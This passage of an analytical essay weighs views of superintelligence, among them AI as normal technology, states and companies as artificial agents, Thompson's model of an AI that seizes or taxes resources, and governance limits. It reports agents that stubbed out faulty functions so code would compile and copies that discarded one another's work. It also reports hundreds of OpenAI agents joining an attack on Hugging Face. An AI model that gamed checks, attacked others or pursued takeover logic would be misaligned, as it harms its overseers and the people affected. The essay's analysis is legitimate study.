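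Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. But they don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design would not overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems.

### How slowly inventions spread

The best-developed part of their argument is about how long new technology takes to spread. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the product that uses it, and the product's diffusion, or spread into everyday use. A large language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion begins when people try the editor, and continues as companies change their jobs and procedures to make use of it. Diffusion tends to be slow. Factory owners who first installed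 electric motors, for example, had to reorganise their factories before they benefited much from the motors.

Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

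The AI Futures Project, however, argues in its reply that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, rather than cautious ones such as hospitals and courts, and that the ones that matter most are AI labs, governments and militaries. It cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. A lab that used its own systems to build better ones would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI.

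*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This seems right to me. Slow adoption would give people longer to prepare, but a system that took thirty years to spread through an army could still have aims of its own. So the case for treating it as a tool has to rest on the argument about control.

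### An input that everyone can buy

Another argument is that Aschenbrenner is right about much of AI's importance but wrong to compare it with the atomic bomb. Every modern army depends on electricity, and no one could make tanks or missiles without it. Yet no government put all its electrical engineers in a secret laboratory. Private companies generate most of the power, armed forces buy what they need, and only the last few steps in making a weapon have to be secret. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of the supply chain.

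On this view, AI is an input to thousands of products. A model becomes militarily useful when someone combines it with classified maps, intelligence reports and knowledge of how a particular force fights. Armed forces already know how to guard that information. The Pentagon could therefore buy the same model as a bank and still have a capability the bank lacked. The commercial models on its GenAI.mil website fit this view well.

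One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a government trying to keep AI from its rivals would have something definite to guard, as it does with uranium enrichment. A spy can steal a trained model, unlike a power station, by copying the file that contains its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training a leading model also takes a vast number of advanced chips, which few countries can make or buy.

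The answer may depend on how much extra work a model needs before it is useful. If a superintelligence could complete almost any task on request, the finished model would be a military asset by itself, and governments would have strong reasons to restrict access to it. If it needed a lot of equipment and local knowledge, access to the model would matter less than skill in using it. Aschenbrenner assumes something close to the first case when he predicts a single guarded project.

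### Power through the whole economy

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy, and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance between countries more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer was invented for commercial navigation, but it also exposed distant countries to European navies by letting sailors determine their longitude precisely. Steamships and quinine later extended the reach of European armies. Pruet and colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells a general-purpose technology, although they also interviewed senior national security officials.

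If they are right, the rival government in our example should find out how widely the other country's laboratories, factories and offices use AI, as well as whether the ministry has a secret machine in its basement. The money for AI is already in the civilian economy. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and Pruet and colleagues put the Defense Department's entire research, development and testing budget for 2025 at about $140 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Jeffrey Ding, who studies competition between countries, with influencing their account of the gap between inventing a technology and spreading it.

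A general-purpose technology can still produce sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, from 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The US Navy's new missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, would face this improved sensing before the last of them had gone on its first patrol.

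They give a second example, from planning. Suppose a move looks attractive for eight steps but turns out to be a trap on the ninth. A commander whose system looks ten steps ahead can set the trap, and an enemy whose system looks only eight steps ahead will walk into it. A small difference in foresight then makes a large difference to the result. So AI could spread through the economy like electricity and still give one side a sudden advantage. In both examples, the people using it would remain in charge.

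### How the normal-technology view has fared

In February 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, Pruet and colleagues estimated that about one person in ten worldwide used large AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a product's reach is a poor measure of its diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and what they use it for.

A study that Narayanan cites found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a change in the product can quickly remove some obstacles to adoption. Surveys of doctors give mixed evidence. The AI Futures Project cites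 one in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Capability has risen much faster than adoption. Pruet and colleagues describe single models that write software, solve some advanced mathematical problems and reason strategically. They estimate that the AI chips in the United States could in one day produce several times as much text as all the books ever written contain. Yet they judge that AI has not qualitatively changed the foundations of national power, either because it is not capable enough or because nobody has found the right way to use so much output. This rapid progress does not contradict the claim that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they expected gradual effects "even if capabilities continue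 to advance rapidly", and that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view.

Progress in capability could refute one of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has become about as accurate as experts, which is consistent with the prediction. But AI reached that level only in the year before they wrote, and much further improvement would start to count against the prediction.

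Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, it is most likely about AI self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it and expected automation to play a gradually larger role in AI development. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous growth, but thinks it will be very fast, and points out that AI labs already use their latest models in their own work. This use of models is consistent with both accounts. If progress sped up sharply as the models took over more of the research, Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to explain.

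None of these figures measures whether people can control a more capable system, and the adoption figures cover civilian life, not armed forces. Militaries may adopt AI faster because they fear falling behind, but they also have to absorb what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

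In a ministry, the procedures that slow adoption often also keep people in control. When officers must approve each plan, a superintelligence can do less for them. If the ministry dropped that requirement to keep up with a rival, it would get more use out of the system but give up one of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

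## The view that states and corporations are already agents of this kind

A third group of writers thinks states and corporations are powerful artificial agents that people have lived with for centuries. They can accept that the ministry's superintelligence might become a party in its own right and still deny that it would be the first of its kind. To learn how to control it, they look at how people have tried, with mixed success, to control governments and companies.

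### The state as an artificial man

The comparison goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of a period of civil war. He called the state an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, which people build for their own protection. In his analogy, sovereignty is the soul that moves the body, officials are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, and laws are the reason and will. He compared sedition to illness and civil war to death.

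Hobbes thought people needed such a creature because, without a power over all of them, each had good reason to fear the others. In his account, they therefore agree among themselves to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. The sovereign is not a party to the agreement, so its subjects cannot accuse it of breaking the terms. Hobbes accepted this because he thought disputes over the sovereign's authority led back to civil war. A ministry that commissioned a superintelligence would have a similar problem, since a system strong enough to defeat any enemy might also be too strong for the ministry to restrain.

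In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman describes states and corporations as robots that people began building a few hundred years ago. Silicon Valley uses "the Singularity" for a future moment when machines that can decide and act for themselves overrun us, and Runciman claims this has already happened once. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he credits these older machines with superhuman capacities to process vast amounts of data, make decisions that would baffle an individual, and pursue projects that outlast everyone who started them.

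In The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, Runciman calls Hobbes's state "a robot with a human face". It had to look human to control people, but be mechanical to last, because ancient states built on direct human dealings all eventually fell apart. One danger was that the robot would be too weak, and that more ruthless and efficient artificial creatures would outdo it. A government that commissioned a superintelligence might be building such a creature in its own defence ministry.

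Runciman is fairly hopeful about control. *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports his view that societies should not abandon human judgement, and should adapt the checks and balances they have applied to governments and corporations to AI. Such checks can take decades to establish, though, and people living under a new superintelligence might not have that long. England did not get its Bill of Rights, which limited what a monarch could do without Parliament, until 1689, 38 years after *Leviathan*.

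### How a group can want what none of its members want

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) points out that economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, by treating them as agents with goals. He argues that if our best explanations of a group's behaviour need this assumption, we have a provisional reason to believe it. He therefore disagrees with the sceptical view that states and companies don't really want anything, and that "France wants a treaty" is shorthand for what some French officials want. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one wouldn't explain anything better.

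List argues that an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on both. A defence ministry meets these conditions with its intelligence assessments, its war aims and its armed forces. An AI system can meet them too. List concludes that an agent's "hardware" can be biological, electronic or social, and that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence with social hardware.

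Groups can hold views that none of their members share. Suppose a council of three advisers must decide whether to strike an enemy first, and all agree that a strike makes sense only if an attack is coming, the strike would work and the country's allies would support the strike. The first adviser doubts only that an attack is coming, the second only that the strike would work, and the third only that the allies would support it, so each adviser opposes the strike. But if they vote on the three conditions separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the council orders a strike that all three advisers oppose.

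List's main concern is who should answer for the results. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks the law might have avoided it by holding the company itself responsible. AI could create the same gap, because the ministry's system might bomb a hospital even if the officers who ran it, the minister who authorised it and the engineers who designed it had all been careful.

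He therefore recommends that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, including military ones, only if engineers have built the system to work as a moral agent, one that can reason about right and wrong, or somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. A reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement can plausibly fill the gap only where there are separate grounds for holding a group responsible. A superintelligence raises a more basic difficulty, because liability applies after the harm is done, and a ministry that had lost control of its system might be unable to compensate anyone.

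List also identifies a difference between group agents and AI systems that weakens his parallel. A group agent is made up of people and can act only when some of them do, whereas people create an AI system but are not part of it. Once running, the system may need little or no human input, so it could become more autonomous than any company or state. By the composition test, a superintelligence would still be a new kind of actor.

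### Companies as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross draws a gloomier lesson from the comparison. His December 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future* called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. In his account, they have goals and legal personality, and can replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. A chief executive can train a company to serve personal wishes up to a point, but the company can also remove a chief executive who damages it. According to Boing Boing (2017), the writer Ted Chiang has drawn the same comparison.

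Stross was responding to the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. He thought such things already existed in the form of corporations. A brewer and an insurer have different official goals, but both have to bring in money or go bust. They usually do so by selling beer or insurance, but sometimes they change their surroundings to keep the money coming in. Carmakers, for example, have lobbied for laws and town plans that suit cars better than trams.

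Companies all seek revenue, which resembles instrumental convergence, but they do so partly because competition removes those that don't. A military system might not face that pressure. A ministry's superintelligence would not go bankrupt, so the history of companies does not by itself show that the system would start gathering resources.

Stross's lesson about control comes from government regulation, which he credits with making cars much safer than in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra. But regulators fail in two common ways. First, few people outside an industry understand it well enough to regulate it, so agencies hire insiders, who may go on serving their old employers, a problem known as regulatory capture. Second, rules arrive too late. Stross said the European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s,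 but it came in 2011, when websites had other ways of tracking people.

Both failures seem likely with a military superintelligence. Most people qualified to inspect it would have worked for the company that built it, and secrecy would leave even fewer inspectors to choose from. Stross thought the lag would be even worse with true AI, because it would change too fast for the law. Five years before ChatGPT, he did not expect self-directed, human-like AI soon, but his argument about regulators does not depend on that forecast.

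### What states might teach about controlling AI

Micha Elsner's *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2025) uses governments more directly as a guide. Elsner disputes the common assumption that a superintelligence would have no precedent, so that we could predict its behaviour only from first principles. He thinks the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are systems of many cooperating agents. States also combine many different minds to achieve things no individual could, and they already show principal-agent problems and instrumental convergence, both of which worry AI researchers.

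Political philosophy then offers two remedies. The first is the liberal idea of checks and balances. In a system of many AI agents, separate agents might have to plan an attack, approve it, and control the communications link to the missiles. The second comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that a government's power depends on people's continuing support and that violence cannot replace it. Elsner suggests that members' preferences could limit an artificial system as they limit a state.

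Both remedies need members who can disagree. If the planning agent, the approving agent and the one guarding the link were copies of a single model, they might make the same mistake or want the same thing, in which case separating their roles would provide no check. The comparison also fits Bostrom's collective superintelligence much better than a single mind of far higher quality, which would have no members to withhold their support.

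Elsner also warns that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions, and that this could destabilise relations between countries. He adds that competition between states is both a model for how dangerous AI might behave and a reason governments would build it. The imagined ministry, which wants a superintelligence because its rival might get one, is an example of both.

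The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* also compares AI to institutions, but the comparison does not depend on AI being an agent. It groups large language models with bureaucracies, markets and democracy as ways of reorganising relations among people. On this view, the ministry's system might be more like a new administrative procedure than a new commander. The account was written for language models, though, and would be hard to apply to a superintelligence that pursued its own aims.

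### A superintelligence that behaved like a king

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what would happen if a superintelligence cared nothing for people, wanted resources and was stronger than any government. He answers with theories that economists developed for kings, warlords and bandits. In his example, the system wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

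In the mildest case people can still punish theft, perhaps by limiting the system's electricity or computing power. The threat works only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they lose 10 units of value from a theft and would lose 30 by punishing it, they will let it go, and a system that foresees this will steal. A ministry at war might lose especially much by punishing theft, because cutting its own superintelligence's computing power would weaken its defences.

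Thompson then supposes that nobody can punish the system but equally strong rivals exist elsewhere. If the system takes everything, people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. A patient system will therefore take only part of the zinc so that people don't leave. This protection fails if the rivals collude or people cannot leave, and states at war often close their borders.

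People who cannot leave depend on their ruler having a stake in what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument by comparing a roving bandit with one who settles down and becomes a ruler. Suppose a population produces 100 a year. A bandit who seizes everything once and moves on gets 100. A ruler who takes 50 every year leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, so they keep producing. If the ruler values each year's takings at 0.9 of the previous year's, they are worth 50 + 45 + 40.5 + ... = 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500 in total, so self-interest alone is reason enough to prefer taking 50 a year to seizing everything once.

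Thompson states the general condition for a superintelligence. Let S be what it gets in the year it seizes everything, T the amount it could take every year as tax, and s its yearly income after a seizure, when people have less reason to work. Let δ be the value it puts on next year compared with this year. It will tax rather than seize if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S at 100, T at 50 and s at 0, δ has to be at least 0.5 for taxing to be worth as much as seizing. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this threshold easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. If such a system had a δ of 0.4, a yearly tax of 50 would be worth only about 83 to it, so it would do better to seize the 100.

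But a system that could live for ever might not expect to. If it cared about the future as much as the present but had only a 40 per cent chance of surviving each year, taxing would again be worth about 83. A military superintelligence would have more reason than most to worry about its survival, since its enemies would want to destroy it and its own ministry might plan to replace it.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has one chance to take what it wants and no stake in the future. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more zinc, it has to pay for it in advance. Thompson takes this arrangement from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, where weaker producers traded on credit with people strong enough to rob them. The system will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.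 If trade is worth 100 to it and ignoring people is worth 60, it has to value goods delivered later at least 60% as much as goods delivered now. Otherwise it ignores people, who live at subsistence.

The worst outcome therefore requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail together. These results follow from payoffs that Thompson assumes, and nobody can yet check them against a real superintelligence. The model also treats humanity as a single player, whereas real producers would have to agree to keep their output low, and anyone who secretly made more could hope to sell it. Survival also doesn't guarantee a good life. People are worse off with each step of the argument, and Thompson says the case of a ruler with a stake in output would also cover slavery, in which an owner has reason to keep slaves fed and healthy enough to work.

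### If the ruler does not need its subjects

The main objection is that Olson's ruler holds back only because people produce something the ruler cannot get without them. Suppose machines could keep output at 100 a year with nobody working. A ruler that seized everything would then get 100 every year, worth 1,000 at the same discount rate, while one that kept taking half would still get 500. In Thompson's notation, s has risen from 0 to 100, but his model assumes that s stays below T.

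The older artificial agents, states and companies, have always needed people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If that need is what has kept them tolerable, we can learn little from their history about an agent that doesn't need people. People could lose this protection before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people can lose influence over economies, cultures and states, including the influence they have through voting and consumer choice.

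Thompson answers with an argument from comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence were better than people at everything, its attention would be scarce. Suppose that in an hour it could either mine zinc worth 100 or design machines worth 1,000. It would lose 900 for each hour it spent mining, so it would do better to leave the mining to people, even if a person mined zinc worth only 10 an hour, and it would then have a population worth taxing.

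This works as long as the choice is between people and the superintelligence's own attention. But the system could also build simple mining robots that needed very little of its attention. If a robot cost less to run than a miner cost to feed, the superintelligence would have no reason to keep the miner. Horses were always cheaper than engineers for pulling a plough, but farmers still replaced the horses once they could buy tractors.

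Thompson also considers a self-sufficient system that wants nothing people own but might harm them in passing, for instance by polluting their air. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's analysis of bargaining over such harms to suggest that people could pay the system to stop, provided that making and enforcing the deal did not cost too much. He adds that the greater the harm, the harder people would try to find a way to pay. But they would still have to offer something the system could not more easily make or take for itself, and Thompson does not say what that might be.

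## How a superintelligence would differ from an organisation of people

A superintelligence would pass the composition test because it would contain no people. That would matter little if it otherwise worked like a ministry. List regards companies and AI systems as agents with different hardware, but this view doesn't settle how much difference the hardware makes. People who think it makes a large difference usually mention that the system would be faster and could copy itself exactly, and that the copies could share a memory and a single purpose and would work without consent or pay. Some of these features would give a government more of what it already has, while others have no counterpart in any organisation of people.

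### Speed, and the work that has to wait

Governments already speed up their thinking by hiring more people and dividing the work among them. An AI system could take this much further, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ministry's intelligence agency has 5,000 analysts who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 10 million hours in total. The ministry also runs 100,000 copies of an AI system that is exactly as good as an analyst but thinks ten times as fast and never stops. A year has 8,760 hours, so the copies do the equivalent of 100,000 × 8,760 × 10 = 8.76 billion hours of work, 876 times as much as the analysts.

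Much of this advantage comes from the number of copies and the hours they work. There are 20 times as many copies as analysts, and each copy works 4.38 times as many hours, so a government that employed 438,000 analysts in shifts could match the system on both counts. The remaining factor of ten comes from faster thinking, which the government could not match by hiring more people. If a line of reasoning takes one analyst ten weeks and can't be split up, extra analysts don't help, but a single copy would finish it in under two days.

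The ministry would not get its results 876 times sooner, though, because some of the work cannot go any faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If p is the share of a task that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a tenth of the agency's work has to wait for physical tests or human approval. Then p is 0.9, s is 876, and the whole task goes only about 9.9 times faster. A project that used to take ten years would still take just over one, because the nine years of analysis would shrink to less than four days but the year of waiting would not change.

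Doubling the number of copies would raise the factor from 9.90 to only 9.95, while halving the waiting time would raise it to 19.6. A ministry in a hurry would therefore gain far more by dropping approvals than by buying computers, but its officers need those approvals to stay in charge. Speed is a difference of degree, but each human check takes up a much larger share of the total time when the analysts are fast.

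### Copies, memory and purpose

A ministry that wants a second brilliant analyst has to find one or spend years training one, with no guarantee of success. It can duplicate an AI system by copying a file, and the copy will have the same skills and blind spots. Organisations use manuals and drill to make people work alike, but no training can reproduce a person, so exact copying is a difference in kind.

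In May 2026, copies of Anthropic's Claude model translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026), who supervised the work, describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The original program had 535,496 lines of code. At the busiest point, about 64 copies were working at once, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

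Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found an unreleased version of Bun. This supports the claim that Anthropic is using the new program, but not the figures for time and cost.

The copies had the same training but did not share a memory. Each worked in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and they coordinated through written documents, much as a bureaucracy does. One of these documents was a guide to translating common patterns in the code. When Sumner first set the copies to work on all 1,448 files, within about two minutes they were running commands that shelved, restored and then discarded one another's unfinished work. He stopped this by banning those commands,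 but the work then went too slowly, so he divided the copies among four separate working folders.

So far, shared memory among AI agents works like a very fast filing system. Aguirre thinks superintelligent systems could go further, holding enormous quantities of information "in mind" at once and forming larger and more effective groups than people can. If everything one copy learned became immediately available to all the others, the ministry would have a capability that no staff college can provide, but it might not want it. Intelligence agencies keep secrets from most of their own staff so that one traitor cannot betray everything, and a system in which every copy knew everything would lose that protection.

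It is harder to judge whether a superintelligence would be more united in purpose than an organisation. A ministry's departments compete for money and protect their own projects, and copies of one model may have a similar bias. Sumner found that a copy that had written some code was biased towards getting it accepted, so he had at least two other copies review each change. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the change was wrong. They caught errors that could have crashed the program, so copies of one model can check each other to some extent if they have different information and different jobs. They would probably still miss mistakes that the model was generally prone to make. Agents can also diverge without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according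 to the evaluation group METR.

One advantage of copies is that a manager can change their behaviour unusually quickly. When told to make every part of the program compile (pass the first automatic check that it is valid code), some of Sumner's agents replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner edited the instructions, and the agents stopped within a few hours. Officials also sometimes meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose, but a ministry may need years to end the practice. A harmful instruction would spread through the copies just as quickly, and there would be no experienced staff to ignore it.

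### Working without consent or pay

The copies that rewrote Bun received no wages, but somebody had to pay for the computing. The difference in cost is therefore one of degree, though it may be large enough to change what a government attempts. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, because it would have meant a year without other improvements.

A superintelligence could operate with the consent of far fewer people than an organisation needs. An agency of 5,000 depends on most of its staff not resigning, leaking documents or refusing orders. Copies of an AI system cannot resign, although their builder can train them to refuse certain tasks or make them worse at them. For example, Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model for *Can AI agents conduct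 open-ended AI research?* (2026). A ministry that replaced its analysts with such a system would no longer need thousands of employees to cooperate, but it would depend on the few people who decided what the model would do. This is a difference of kind, because no existing army or agency can operate with so few willing people.

### Whether many minds make a better one

The agency in the worked example does far more analysis than before, but none of it is better than a good analyst's. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would need to be cleverer than a good analyst, which raises the question of whether enough ordinary minds working together could match it.

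Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a group equivalent of general intelligence in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources, and found the same pattern among the groups. A single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in group performance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

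In the first study, this factor also predicted how well a group would play draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average intelligence of the group's members predicted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.18 that could have been due to chance. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, how a group works together matters more than how clever its members are, and a ministry filled with brilliant copies would not necessarily be a brilliant organisation.

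A review of 14 studies, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the main effects reliably. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports a later experiment with 85 students in 29 groups, in which two factors fitted the results better than one. It also cites work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, almost the opposite of Woolley's finding.

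Woolley also took part in a larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that it used only the original team's studies. The independent failures remain unexplained, and we can't learn much about a ministry from any of these experiments, since the groups had at most six members and usually worked together for a few hours.

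A chess game from 1999 was a more dramatic test of numbers against quality. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. They had a day to choose each move and advice from four young experts. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. The team played far above the level of its average member, partly because the voters could recognise good advice. For much of the game they followed the recommendations of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four experts. A single game cannot show how much of the team's strength came from the crowd and how much from its advisers, but it suggests that good organisation can bring a large group close to the level of its best members without necessarily taking it beyond the best individual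 outside it.

The evidence on AI agents supports a similar conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished AI papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Each main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, did all the engineering themselves, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

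The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own early approaches, then dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to a detection problem, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no solution existed. Both left more than half of their running budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents usually added caveats without changing direction. Extra copies might not have helped, since the agents already had time, money and subagents they did not use well.

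The study is small, and Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. On the other hand, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators to predict the results, and most of those who replied expected, wrongly, that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. People who underestimated the agents' engineering ability could also underestimate how soon the agents' judgement will improve.

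Anthropic's figures on its own research sound more impressive, but they are compatible with the rejected papers, because a system can lead many tasks inside a research programme where people set the questions and standards. The company said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. An earlier post, *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May. Kirgis and colleagues note that this post also cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model.

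The Bun agents succeeded at an enormous task partly because they could check their work. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks, so an agent could try a change and run the tests again. Wars and open-ended research questions have no such test suite. A ministry's system might therefore be superb at designing a component to a fixed specification well before its strategic advice deserved the same trust. If people had to supply the judgement, and that made up a third of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the agency's 876-fold advantage to a threefold one.

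### Rulers whom nobody can follow

If a system did become much better than people at judgement as well, it would create a problem that theories of government have not had to consider. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls, for instance, thought that political power was legitimate only if its holders could justify it with reasons that citizens could follow. Joseph Raz thought that people could accept an authority without understanding its reasoning if obeying it helped them do what they already had reason to do, but that they still had to be able to judge its record.

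Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must renew its mandate periodically, and it tries to do its job. He chooses this favourable case so that any problems he finds do not depend on the system being hostile. He then assesses it on six dimensions.

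| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, beyond being good at it | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, an obligation to answer questions, and penalties for failure | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
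| Non-domination | Nobody has unchecked power to interfere in others' lives | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Higher authorities do only what lower ones cannot | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down everything else | Fails, but better design might repair it |

Subsidiarity fails because there is always a case for giving more tasks to a system that does everything better. Legislatures might hand it one task after another, each time for good reasons. It might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards, or the boundary of its mandate might be vague from the start. Rost suggests a remedy for each problem: constitutional limits that are hard to change, rules for crises agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. The ministry would face the emergency problem most often, because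 it exists to deal with war.

Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system. Rost thinks several systems that checked one another might solve this, though copies of a single model would not be enough.

He does not think better institutions would be enough for legitimacy and non-domination. On legitimacy, he distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for looking inside AI systems might solve the first problem but not the second. Non-domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, concerns what a ruler could do, even if the ruler never does it. Governments normally reduce such power by restructuring oversight or replacing officials, but replacing officials would not reduce power that comes from the system's superior ability.

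Rost's account is about authority, but the ministry's system might only give advice. In a 2016 case he discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret algorithm that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, but did not let the algorithm determine the sentence. This restriction works as long as judges can form their own opinions. Officers who could not evaluate the system's battle plans, but knew that the last forty had worked, would find it hard to treat the next one as mere advice.

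One objection is that Rost has built his conclusion into his premises. If legitimate rulers must give reasons that citizens can follow, a ruler whose reasons nobody can follow will fail by definition. Rost replies that his framework is not rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that it does not condemn every institution, but they do not answer the objection about superintelligence. In his better reply, he accepts that the framework has democratic commitments, and asks in each case whether a failure counts against the system or reveals a limit of the theory. Someone who cares only about results could then reject the requirement to give reasons, but would still need an independent way to tell whether the results were good.

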